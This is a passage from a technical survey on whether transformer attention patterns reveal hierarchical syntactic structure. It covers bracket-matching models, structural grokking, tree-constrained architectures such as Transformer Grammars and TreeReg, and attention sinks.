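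| Token | Depth | `[` at depth 1 | `(` at depth 2 | `(` at depth 3 | `[` at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `)` | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| `[` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `]` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled to length 1 | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Both completed pairs disappear from the average. The last token has depth 2, so the feed-forward part only has to check which slot for depth 2 is filled. The round bracket's slot is filled, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. This head gave that round bracket a seventh of its weight, the same as every other token, whereas a stack-like head would have put all its weight there.

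The rescaling, part of layer normalization, keeps this working on long strings. If another 100 completed pairs followed, each open bracket's share of the average would fall from 1/7 to 1/207, but rescaling would bring both slots back to 0.71.

The first layer can also find the depth with equal weights. It averages +1 for open brackets and −1 for closing ones in one slot, while the start token puts a 1 in another. For this prefix the averages are 2/7 and 1/7, and their ratio is the depth, 2. Without the start token, `[(` and `[([(` would produce identical averages, even though their depths are 2 and 4.

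### The balance condition

Equal weights are only one of many patterns that work. Wen and colleagues define a token's contribution as e raised to its attention score, multiplied by its value vector after subtracting the mean. For every matched pair, the balance condition is

contribution of the open bracket + contribution of its closing partner = 0

If the closing bracket's value vector is half as long as its partner's and points the opposite way, it needs twice the attention weight. That ratio must stay the same whichever closing bracket is attending, because the value vectors don't change. But the condition doesn't limit how much weight the pair gets in total or how the weight is divided between pairs, which is why many different attention patterns can satisfy it.

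Their first theorem concerns two-layer transformers with what they call a minimal first layer, meaning that its output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The maximum depth is fixed, and layer normalization always rescales to the same length. The theorem has two parts:

- Balance is necessary for optimal prediction at every string length, provided every bracket's value vector is nonzero after subtracting the mean.
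- Balance is also sufficient in the following sense. If the first layer's vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), there is a value matrix and a six-layer feed-forward part that make the model's predictions optimal.

Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all the scores are the same. A transformer with uniform attention in both layers and no information about position can therefore process these strings at any length.

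The proof of necessity repeatedly inserts the same matched pair. If each pair leaves a remainder, the remainders add up until they outweigh the open brackets. Suppose each inserted pair in the example left 0.01 in some otherwise empty slot. After 1,000 pairs, that slot would hold 10 before averaging, compared with 1 for each open bracket, and rescaling would reduce each open bracket's value to about 0.10 instead of 0.71. A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N. In these models, the remainder from each pair, relative to the part of the output that matters, must be no larger than a constant divided by N.

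The sufficiency result assumes a transformer that rescales the attention output before adding the token's existing vector. GPT-style models usually don't use this order. If the rescaling comes after the addition, the attention output shrinks towards zero on long strings while the existing vector stays the same size. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the result then fails.

The other limit is that a minimal first layer makes an exact stack-like pattern impossible for some strings. In `()([]`, both round open brackets have depth 1, so their first-layer vectors are identical and the last token must give them equal attention, although only the second is still open. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using position to find the latest bracket. Since a minimal first layer can itself explain why a model lacks the stack-like pattern, models with ordinary first layers are a better test of which patterns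 training tends to produce.

### What training produced

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. Every model chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time on strings like those in training. Most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like, and the patterns differed between models trained from different random starting points.

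The researchers compared the attention patterns that models trained from 40 random starts produced on one string of 16 brackets. They measured the variation between two patterns as the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights.

| Model | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position information | 2.27 |
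| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

Orderly attention patterns can differ from one another more than random ones do, so the score doesn't show that the ordinary models' attention is close to random. Random rows tend to spread their weight and so resemble one another, while two rows sharply focused on different tokens differ by 2. Orderly patterns did differ more than random ones when the models were trained on strings that could stop before all their brackets were closed. Variation rose to 11.92 with position information and 14.51 without it, mainly because some models attended to the current token and others to the beginning of the string.

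The low score for minimal first layers means that different starts agreed under one group of settings, not that those models found the stack. Changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded brackets still produced very different patterns. The plotted patterns are more direct evidence against a stack than any of these scores, but Wen and colleagues, unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues, don't report how often the largest weight fell on the correct bracket.

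The most convincing experiment fixed the attention weights to be uniform and trained the rest of the model. The resulting models were more than 99 percent accurate. Their attention can't show anything about the nesting because it is the same for every string of a given length.

An orderly attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy Dyck strings, and it reached over 90 percent accuracy. Its attention went mostly to closing brackets, but this doesn't explain how the model copies, because the residual stream already holds each token's identity and the model can copy without attention.

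### Had the models learned to parse?

The models in these experiments may never have learned to parse. Their accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets was far from perfect, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary training didn't find the correct algorithm. If so, it isn't surprising that the models' attention doesn't show a stack.

The earlier results from Ebrahimi and colleagues give this objection some support. With two bracket types and strings of 76 to 100 brackets, the model without a start token got only 14.5 percent of strings entirely right, while the stack-like model got 93.3 percent. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) adds related evidence by translating small transformers into programs, then removing every part that the model's answers don't depend on. This often recovered short programs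 that counted brackets from models that handled longer strings of bounded depth. Across the paper's tasks, the method failed on models that did not generalize to longer inputs, and such models may have no simple algorithm to recover.

The theorem partly answers the objection, since it shows that even a model that predicts perfectly at every length can have uniform attention. But it proves only that such a model exists, not that training would produce one.

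Wen and colleagues also added a penalty during training to improve the models. They put a block of nested, fully matched brackets in front of a string and penalized the model if its predictions for that string changed. Adding `[[]]` in front of `(`, for example, should make no difference. The penalty depends only on the model's outputs, not on its attention patterns. It made the contributions of matched pairs more balanced and improved accuracy on the long strings.

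This is good evidence that learning to ignore completed pairs matters for generalization. Generalization is less consistently linked to measured balance. Among ordinarily trained models with minimal first layers, the less balanced ones did worse on long strings. This correlation disappeared for strings that could stop early, though the penalty still helped on them. Wen and colleagues don't report how stack-like the attention was after training with the penalty, so the experiment doesn't completely answer the sceptic.

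### Bracket models that do use a stack-like pattern

Stack-like attention also appeared outside the 2020 experiments. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. At closing brackets, the second layer gave about 98 to 99.7 percent of its attention to the bracket at the top of the stack. Uniform attention would have given that bracket about 1.3 percent.

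They also tested whether the models used this attention. On harder versions of the task, blocking the link to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. Probes could read the depth of the brackets from the residual stream, but removing the directions the probes found barely affected accuracy. So attention was a better guide than the probes to what these models used.

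The studies may differ because of the number of slots that cancellation requires. Two bracket types and four depths need 8 slots, which easily fit in the 50-number vectors that Wen and colleagues used. Twenty types and ten depths need 200, but the largest models of Sharma and colleagues had only 64 numbers per vector. Pointing to a single bracket avoids this problem. The studies also differed in other ways, including training data, and neither tested this explanation.

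Sharma and colleagues also found variety among models trained from four random starts on a simple task of matching verbs to subjects. All four scored above 99 percent. Blocking the link from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of them, so the fourth must have had another way to get the answer. The bracket evidence as a whole shows that a model can track nesting without the nesting being visible in its attention, and that some training setups are more likely than others to produce such models.

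### Sparse attention and late generalization

The second case comes from the follow-up study by Murty and colleagues described earlier, in which the training examples fitted both a word-order rule and a structural rule. Its models process English sentences, and its measure of attention is much cruder. The researchers trained ten models of each depth from different random starts.

When models were trained to turn statements into questions, the training loss stopped falling after about 10,000 steps, but accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules kept improving long afterwards. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, because "grokking" was already the term for generalization that appears well after a model has fit its training data. Earlier studies had stopped training too soon and reported accuracies below 20 percent on these tests. With up to 300,000 steps, the average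 accuracy over random starts reached about 80 percent.

Models of intermediate depth did best, and most of their runs eventually passed 80 percent on the distinguishing sentences. The unsuccessful models reached a similar training loss, so they had learned the training data about as well.

To see what distinguished the successful models, the researchers tracked three properties during training: the size of the weights, the tree score and the sparsity of attention. Sparsity is the negative of the average entropy, where the entropy of one row of attention weights is

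H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

An attention row that gives 0.97 to one token and 0.01 to each of three others has an entropy of about 0.17. A row that gives 0.25 to each of the four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. Sparsity is the negative of entropy, so the first row has the higher sparsity, −0.17 compared with −1.39. Murty and colleagues included this measure because earlier theoretical work had linked very sparse attention to the emergence of linguistic structure.

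Sparsity rose during training at every depth they compared. It was highest in the shallow models, which never learned the structural rule, so it didn't identify the models that generalized. The tree score did, as noted earlier. (The paper's introduction gives a different order and says that sparsity increases with depth. But even that order would not pick out the intermediate models.)

A sparsity measure might not detect a tree because it records how concentrated attention is, regardless of which tokens receive it. The entropy of a row stays the same if its weights are moved to different tokens, so a head that links every verb to its subject can have exactly the same sparsity as one that always attends to the previous word.

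Averaging over heads hides even more. These models had four heads per layer, so a 2-layer model had 8 heads and a 10-layer model had 40. Two heads that tracked sentence structure would make up a quarter of the average in the first and a twentieth in the second. Murty and colleagues didn't test whether any single head followed the tree, so their successful models may have contained such heads. The result is evidence against using sparsity as a sign of structure, but it doesn't show that attention in those models lacked structure.

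### How the training data changes the result

The same architecture can learn either rule, depending on its training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models from 50 random starts on the same two tasks, using settings from earlier studies. They focused on center-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in *The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table*. In these sentences, word order is a poor guide to which words belong together.

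The question-formation examples can't include center-embedded sentences, because those would reveal the structural rule. But the training data also includes statements that the model only has to copy, and these can be center-embedded. When Qin and colleagues removed every center-embedded statement, none of the models from 50 starts learned the structural rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. Accuracy on ordinary test questions was 100 percent in both cases, so those questions couldn't show which of the two rules a model had learned.

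Mixed data made training unstable. When as few as 1 percent of the copied statements had the simpler structure, models became much less likely to learn the structural rule. In many runs, accuracy on the distinguishing sentences swung up and down while ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. In the stable runs on these mixtures, accuracy on the distinguishing sentences ended near either 0 or 100 percent, so an average of 50 percent over several random starts could describe none of the individual models.

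The variety of sentence structures in training also affected what models learned. When the copied statements were all center-embedded, models trained on fewer than 5 different syntax trees tended to memorize particular structures, and those trained on 5 to 20 were often unstable. Models trained on at least 50 reliably learned the structural rule. Models that had seen only one kind of center-embedded statement applied the rule to similar sentences, but scored around 25 percent, no better than guessing, on very different ones. So a model that follows the rule in tests on familiar kinds of sentence may not follow it on others.

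These results suggest a way to compare attention with function that avoids the differences in depth that complicate Murty and colleagues' comparison. A tester could compare the tree scores and individual heads of models that have the same depth and training data but learned different rules from different random starts. The measurements should come from the same point in training, because all the models in Qin and colleagues' runs on the original question data first learned the word-order rule, and only some later abandoned it.

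### Comparing the two cases

Together, the studies show that attention sparsity can be a misleading sign of whether a model computes hierarchical structure. A model with uniform attention, the least sparse kind possible, can track nested brackets. The shallow models in Murty and colleagues' comparison had the sparsest attention but never learned the structural rule.

The two failures need different remedies. For the English models, the obvious next step is to examine individual heads, because averaging discards where each one attends. That wouldn't help with the uniform bracket model. Weighted lengths wouldn't help either, because in the worked example every bracket contributes a vector of length 1/7. The structure becomes visible only when a tester adds the vectors across a whole span. Complete phrases such as `()` and `[]` then sum to zero, while unfinished ones do not.

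Neither study is a complete example of the "function only" combination. Wen and colleagues tested whether models predicted the right bracket, not whether a recursive network could reproduce the models' phrase vectors. In the worked example, a completed phrase has no effect on later predictions, but the final vector at its closing bracket also holds information about the open brackets outside it. The phrase's SCI at that layer could therefore be high. Murty and colleagues measured the tree score but did not check whether attention formed a tree.

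Measuring phrase vectors and blocking attention to the top of the stack in the same models would show whether the two kinds of structure appear together. Bracket strings would suit this comparison. Murty and colleagues also trained transformers on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, the same limits that Sharma and colleagues used, but they compared sparsity with the tree score only on the English tasks.

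## Building in tree-shaped attention or tree-structured function

The models in the last two sections either developed tree structure during ordinary training or didn't, so it is hard to tell whether that structure causes better generalization. Researchers can get closer to an answer by building either tree-shaped attention or tree-structured function into a model, through its architecture or its training loss, and measuring what else changes. The experiment needs a control that differs only in lacking the right tree. It also needs a check that the model acquired the intended property, since a model can satisfy a constraint without using the structure.

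### Restricting attention without a parser

*Tree Transformer* changes BERT's design so that words attend mostly within phrases, and the phrases grow from layer to layer. Nobody supplies the phrases. In each layer, every word splits a probability of 1 between linking to its left neighbour and linking to its right one. The link between words i and i + 1 is

link = √(p(i → i + 1) × p(i + 1 → i))

so it is strong only if both words choose each other. The link strength a starts at 0 and can only increase:

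a(layer l) = a(layer l − 1) + (1 − a(layer l − 1)) × link

The model multiplies the attention weight between two words by every link strength that lies between them.

Suppose *apples* has a score of 0.8 for *red* and 0.2 for *are*, while *are* has a score of 0.2 for *apples* and 0.8 for *delicious*. The link between *apples* and *are* is √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2. *Delicious* has only one neighbour, so its score for *are* is 1, and the link between them is √(0.8 × 1) = 0.89. The model therefore multiplies the attention from *apples* to *delicious* by 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.18. If the scores are the same in the second layer, the link between *apples* and *are* rises to 0.36. Eventually every link is close to 1, and the top layers work like those of an ordinary transformer.

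The restriction applies to every head in a layer, which makes it much stronger than a tree found in one head. It still doesn't meet the strict definition of tree-shaped attention, because the multipliers are rarely zero and they act after the softmax, so outside words still use up part of each word's attention.

A ten-layer version, trained to fill in hidden words in newspaper text, produced trees with an F1 of 49.5, against 39.8 for right-branching trees. It also predicted hidden words slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same depth, with a perplexity of 45.7 against 48.5 (lower is better).

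*Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) trained a model of this design on 51 million tokens, compared with 1.1 million in the original work. The link strengths were close to 0.5 in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third. The formula gives exactly these values when every word gives equal weight to its left and right neighbours, so the model had learned almost no preference about which words belong together.

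Small differences between the links still determined a tree for each sentence. In thousands of simple generated sentences, the model joined the determiner to the noun before joining either to the verb 93 percent of the time, as most grammars would. But in phrases like *the happy dog*, it joined *the* to *happy* first 82 percent of the time, and it kept relative clauses together in only 5 percent of cases. Ginn suggests that the model may simply tend to merge the first two words of a sentence.

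Ginn also trained models to detect errors in subject–verb agreement, in three settings:

- **Familiar sentences:** the test sentences resembled the training sentences.
- **New rule needed:** in training, the verb agreed with both its subject and the nearest noun to its left, or with neither. In the test, only the subject gave the right answer.
- **Deep nesting:** training was the same as in the second setting, but the test sentences had an average of 8.5 levels of embedded clauses.

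The scores below are classification F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Familiar sentences | New rule needed | Deep nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT design, no pretraining | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, no pretraining | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

Tree Transformer's largest advantage over the matching BERT was 2.8 points, on deep nesting with pretraining. Without pretraining, it did slightly worse than BERT in both settings that required generalization. In the second setting, a model that used the nearest noun would get every sentence wrong and one that used the subject would get them all right, so none of the models learned either rule reliably.

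This is good evidence against the architecture as a way to learn syntax. It is much weaker evidence about tree-shaped attention, because the pretrained model's links were nearly uniform, so its attention barely followed a tree. Ginn speculates that the larger corpus and longer inputs made the links more uniform.

### Restricting attention with a given parse

The model that Sartran and colleagues call a Transformer Grammar doesn't have to discover the tree, because the training text includes it. *Red apples are delicious* becomes

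`(S (NP red apples NP) NP) (VP are delicious VP) VP) S) S)`

where S, NP and VP stand for sentence, noun phrase and verb phrase. Each closing bracket appears twice. The first copy builds the phrase's vector by attending only to the phrase's parts and brackets. The second copy gathers the wider context and predicts what comes next. Once a phrase is complete, the mask hides its parts from all later tokens.

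| Token | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|
| `apples` | `(S`, `(NP`, `red`, itself |
| `NP)`, first copy | `(NP`, `red`, `apples`, itself |
| `NP)`, second copy | `(S`, first `NP)` |
| `delicious` | `(S`, first `NP)`, `(VP`, `are`, itself |
| `VP)`, first copy | `(VP`, `are`, `delicious`, itself |
| `S)`, first copy | `(S`, first `NP)`, first `VP)`, itself |

Every head in every layer uses this mask, but information about the subject can still reach the verb phrase's vector through *are* and *delicious*.

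Sartran and colleagues trained three kinds of model, 100 of each, on about 40 million words of newspaper text. SyntaxGym, the set of tests in the last column, checks whether a model assigns lower probability to words that break a grammatical pattern than to words that fit it.

| Model | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, documents | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
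| Tree in the text, ordinary attention | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Tree in the text, masked attention | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

Writing the tree into the text raised the SyntaxGym score by 10.7 points, and adding the mask raised it by another 2.3. But the mask made predictions worse, especially in documents, where the model can access each earlier sentence only as a single vector. The masked model did particularly badly compared with the unmasked one on rare words and on words that had appeared in an earlier sentence.

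The gains depend on having the right tree. In further runs, Sartran and colleagues kept the word order but replaced the trees with left-branching trees, right-branching trees, or trees with the branches at each node reversed.

| Trees | SyntaxGym, ordinary attention | SyntaxGym, masked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Left-branching | 64.3 | 57.2 |
| Right-branching | 53.4 | 52.1 |
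| Reversed | 57.3 | 53.9 |

Models given any of the wrong trees scored below 69.5, the score of the models given only words, so extra tokens alone can't explain the improvement. The wrong trees also lowered scores more with the mask, which fits the idea that the mask forces the model to rely on the tree.

### Separating the tree from the mask

*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 designs of this type. Half build phrase vectors with restricted attention, as a Transformer Grammar does. The other half use a small separate network that combines the vectors of a phrase's parts, starting from the words. This network is recursive in the sense of the functional claim, and its output becomes the transformer's input at the closing bracket.

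The results for two-way branching trees written from the bottom up allow the cleanest comparison:

| How the model builds a phrase's vector | Parts hidden afterwards | Perplexity | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special step | No | 21.13 | 78.6 |
| Restricted attention | No | 19.99 | 77.5 |
| Restricted attention | Yes | 21.32 | 79.7 |
| Recursive network | No | 20.51 | 80.1 |
| Recursive network | Yes | 24.15 | 82.4 |

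The model in the fourth row combines tree-structured phrase vectors with ordinary left-to-right attention. It scored slightly better on syntax than either version with restricted attention. But the differences are small, and some may be due to chance, since the scores of Sartran and colleagues' identically designed models had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The guarantee also covers only the vector that enters the transformer, because the layers above can mix in the rest of the sentence.

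Hiding the parts of completed phrases raised perplexity in all eight pairs of designs that differed only in whether those parts were hidden. It also worsened summaries of news articles, as measured by ROUGE, which scores overlap with a reference summary. The four designs tested with hidden parts scored between 16.0 and 18.1, while the matching designs with visible parts scored between 20.3 and 20.8. A model with the tree in its text and no special attention scored 20.9.

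Zhao and colleagues also ran left- and right-branching controls, but only on the model with ordinary attention. SyntaxGym scores fell from 73.1 with the correct trees to 54.2 and 42.5, while a model that was given only words scored 64.1. These controls confirm that the content of the tree matters, but they don't test the mask.

The largest comparison so far appeared in October 2026. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained models with identical text and different attention. They also included pause tokens, meaningless tokens that give a model extra positions to compute with. These are the results for models with 500 million parameters:

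| Text | Attention | Summaries (ROUGE) | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | Ordinary | 23.1 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 14.03 |
| Words, each followed by two pause tokens | Ordinary | 23.4 | 72.7 | 78.2 | 14.03 |
| Words and tree | Ordinary | 23.6 | 83.7 | 80.7 | 13.95 |
| Words and tree | Full Transformer Grammar mask | 20.7 | 83.3 | 79.6 | 15.47 |
| Words and tree | Mask on half the heads | 23.3 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 13.79 |

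Including the tree in the text accounts for the whole gain on BLiMP, and the full mask adds nothing, except in models with 100 million parameters. There, the mask raised the score by another 1.8 points, so it may help small models a little. Masking half the heads gave the lowest perplexity, which suggests that tree-shaped attention is useful alongside unrestricted attention but a poor replacement for it.

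Even the benefit of the tree text shrinks in the largest models. At a billion parameters, the model with the tree in its text averaged 55.9 percent on 11 general tasks, and the model with two pause tokens averaged 55.8. The tree still raised syntax scores, by 0.6 points on BLiMP and 2.4 on SyntaxGym. Wang and colleagues didn't train any masked models at this size. The training data also differed between sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

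Wang and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a model with ordinary attention may compress each phrase at its closing bracket. If so, writing the tree into the text may lead the model to compute a tree-structured function without imposing that structure on it.

### A loss that separates phrases from their context

Nandi and colleagues left the transformer's architecture and input text unchanged and added a term to the training loss, called TreeReg. It acts on the outputs of a few attention heads in one layer. Let hⱼ be those heads' output at word j, scaled to length 1. In a left-to-right model, hⱼ can hold information about every word up to j. Let orth(x, y) be what remains of x after removing the part that points along y. Its length is 0 if the vectors are parallel and 1 if they are at right angles. The loss scores the span from word i to word j as

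independence(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

The first term compares the last word of the span with the word just before the span, and the second compares the word just after the span with the span's last word. The first term is 0 if the span starts the sentence, and the second is 0 if the span ends it. Unlike with SCI, a high score means more independence.

For each constituent, the loss considers every way to split it in two. A split's score s is the sum of the independence scores of its two parts, and

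loss = ln(Σ eˢ over all splits) − s(correct split)

Training lowers the loss by making the correct split score higher than the others. For example, if the vectors at *red* and *apples* in *red apples are delicious* are both (1, 0), and those at *are* and *delicious* are both (0, 1), then splitting after *red* scores 1, after *apples* 2 and after *are* 0. The loss for the whole sentence is ln(e¹ + e² + e⁰) − 2 = 0.41. If all four vectors were at right angles to one another, every split would score 2 and the loss would be 1.10.

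A model can satisfy TreeReg without computing a tree-structured function. A phrase's vector could be (0, 1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 0, 1) in another, and be at right angles to a preceding vector of (1, 0, 0) both times. TreeReg would give both cases a perfect score, but a recursive network couldn't reproduce both vectors. Nandi and colleagues chose right angles because they take less computation than SCI, which needs extra runs of the model.

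They trained a 16-layer model on newspaper text and applied the loss to two of the eight heads in layer 12 every tenth training step. They used random trees as a control.

| Training | BLiMP | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| TreeReg with parser's trees | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| TreeReg with random trees | 73.4 | 71.8 |

The SyntaxGym gain required the correct trees, but random trees produced almost half of the smaller gain on BLiMP. Perplexity rose from 21.6 to 22.3 on the newspaper text and fell from 49.1 to 44.6 on the Penn Treebank, which was outside the training data.

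The effect was larger on the task of turning statements into questions. Average accuracy on the sentences that require the structural rule rose from 42.1 to 99.6 percent, and performance settled after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000. The TreeReg loss also helped an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters, though the gain on syntax was much smaller. After further training on newspaper text, the model scored 85.5 on SyntaxGym with TreeReg and 83.9 without it.

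The model with TreeReg in layer 12 learned the trees. A greedy search using the independence scores recovered trees with an F1 of 95.2 on held-out newspaper text. Trees recovered from the same heads' outputs at other layers were nearly random in layer 1, improved up to layer 12, and were nearly random again by layer 16. A test of only the final layer would therefore have missed the structure.

Nandi and colleagues didn't examine the attention weights. The TreeReg loss constrains what the heads produce but not where they attend. The heads might reduce the loss by attending within each phrase, or by attending widely with the contributions from outside the phrase canceling out. TreeReg would therefore be a natural way to test whether separating phrases from their context leads to tree-shaped attention.

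### A model with both properties

The transformer in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* evaluates nested expressions one level per pass, running the same layer each time and writing the results back into the sequence. The table shows the evaluation of ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), with dashes for positions that hold a vector of zeros.

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | or | 0 | ) | and | ( | not | 0 | ) | ) |
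|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth counted from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth counted from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | ( | – | – | 1 | – | – | and | – | 1 | – | – | ) |
| After pass 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |

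1. **Mask.** The model counts open brackets from each end and selects the positions with the greatest depth, here 2. They form two unbroken groups, (1 or 0) and (not 0), which the model handles separately.
2. **Attention.** Within each group, only the operator collects information. The position of *or* receives the sum of the vectors for 1, 0 and *or*, and the position of *not* receives the sum for 0 and *not*. There is no softmax.
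3. **Feed-forward part.** This works as a lookup table with eight entries, one for each possible combination of an operator and its inputs. Both groups have the value 1.
4. **Update.** The model writes each value at the operator's position and sets the rest of the group to zero. Everything outside the mask stays as it was.

In the second pass, the only remaining group has depth 1. The position of *and* collects the two 1s, and the lookup table gives 1. No brackets remain, so the model stops. Its attention has linked each operator to its inputs, and these links form the expression's tree. Each value depends only on the parts beneath it in the tree.

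However, the timing depends on context. If (not 0) stood beside a more deeply nested expression, the model would evaluate it in a later pass. Someone comparing the vectors for (not 0) in and out of context after the same number of passes could find a difference, even though its value is always the same.

The design can also learn from examples. Models that started from random parameters and trained on expressions of depth 1 and 2 scored 100 percent at every depth from 3 to 30, with 100 test problems per depth. The tasks were true-or-false expressions, arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, and ListOps. All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, and nine of ten succeeded on each of the other two tasks. Because the model repeats its layer, a fixed number of layers doesn't limit the depth it can handle.

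An ordinary transformer that also repeated its layers did poorly at depth 3 after the same training. Its accuracy was 10 to 23 percent on arithmetic, depending on how it encoded position, and 50 to 61 percent on true-or-false expressions, where guessing gives 50 percent. But the two designs also differ in other ways, including the depth counter, the hard mask and the lack of a softmax, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the success comes from tree-shaped attention.

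The perfect scores also depend on every expression being valid and fully bracketed, with at most three inputs per operator. The order of those inputs must not matter, which rules out subtraction. The model finds the tree by counting brackets, so the result doesn't show that it could find one in ordinary language.

### What the experiments establish about cause

The strongest causal finding is that training with correct trees improves syntactic generalization, at least in models with up to a few hundred million parameters. Replacing the trees with wrong ones removed most or all of the benefit in both the tree-text and TreeReg experiments.

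The reason the trees help is less clear. Training on parses gives a model extra information about grammar, which could help without making its attention or phrase vectors tree-structured. One result suggests that the way the model is trained on the parses matters. When Nandi and colleagues replaced the right-angle measure with one based on cosine similarity, the SyntaxGym score fell from 80.0 to 76.4, even though the model saw the same parses. A more direct control would train the same heads to predict the parse without requiring any separation between phrases and their context.

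None of these experiments shows that tree-shaped attention produces tree-structured function, or the reverse, because none imposed only one and then measured both. It would be straightforward to change the words outside a phrase in a Transformer Grammar and see whether the phrase's vector changes, or to delete attention outside the tree in the heads trained with TreeReg and measure the effect.

The experiments also can't show how ordinary models handle syntax, because training may not find the same method that works when researchers build it in. The comparison model without TreeReg had learned some syntax, but its average independence score was nearly the same for constituents (0.66) as for other spans (0.65), so it had not separated phrases in this way. *Tree Transformer* reports a similar result from starting with pretrained BERT instead of random weights. The training loss fell lower,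 but the trees were far worse. The researchers concluded that BERT's heads had learned quite different structures, and that a well-trained transformer can keep lowering its loss without finding sensible trees.

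## Errors in reading structure from attention, and a check for each

Most claims about trees in attention concern models that were not designed to follow a tree. The evidence is usually a set of attention patterns, and six common mistakes can lead a reader to see a tree the model doesn't use or miss one that it does.

### Treating weight as influence

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute often puts most of its weight on a token with a small value vector, such as the start marker described earlier. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

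*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens where it must output zero, its value matrix would have to shrink those tokens to almost nothing, and they would then be missing from the average at the trigger. The weight must therefore go to the start token, which the average leaves out. A model whose attention weights can all be zero solves the same task without a sink.

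If sinks are a way of switching a head off, a model that can switch heads off directly shouldn't need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) by adding gates, numbers that scale a head's output up or down, to models with 7 billion parameters. The sink ratio is a standard measure of how common sinks are.

| Gate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
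| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per head, computed from the current token's vector | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the current token's vector | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head could switch itself off depending on the input. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had found the same in a model with 15 billion parameters. Separate gates for each head cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, while gates shared across heads left it at 30.1 percent. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that this evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the finding may not hold for the models that companies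 now deploy.

A model's design doesn't reliably show whether it has attention sinks. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts, but models that lacked any one of them still formed sinks.

Sinks can produce false trees. If each word links to the earlier word it attends to most, a sink on the first word gives a star with that word at the centre. A sink can also mislead chart parsing, which groups words with similar attention rows, by making the rows more similar. If two words each put 0.9 of their weight on the sink and the remaining 0.1 on different words, the Hellinger distance between their rows is only 0.32. Without the sink it would be 1, the maximum.

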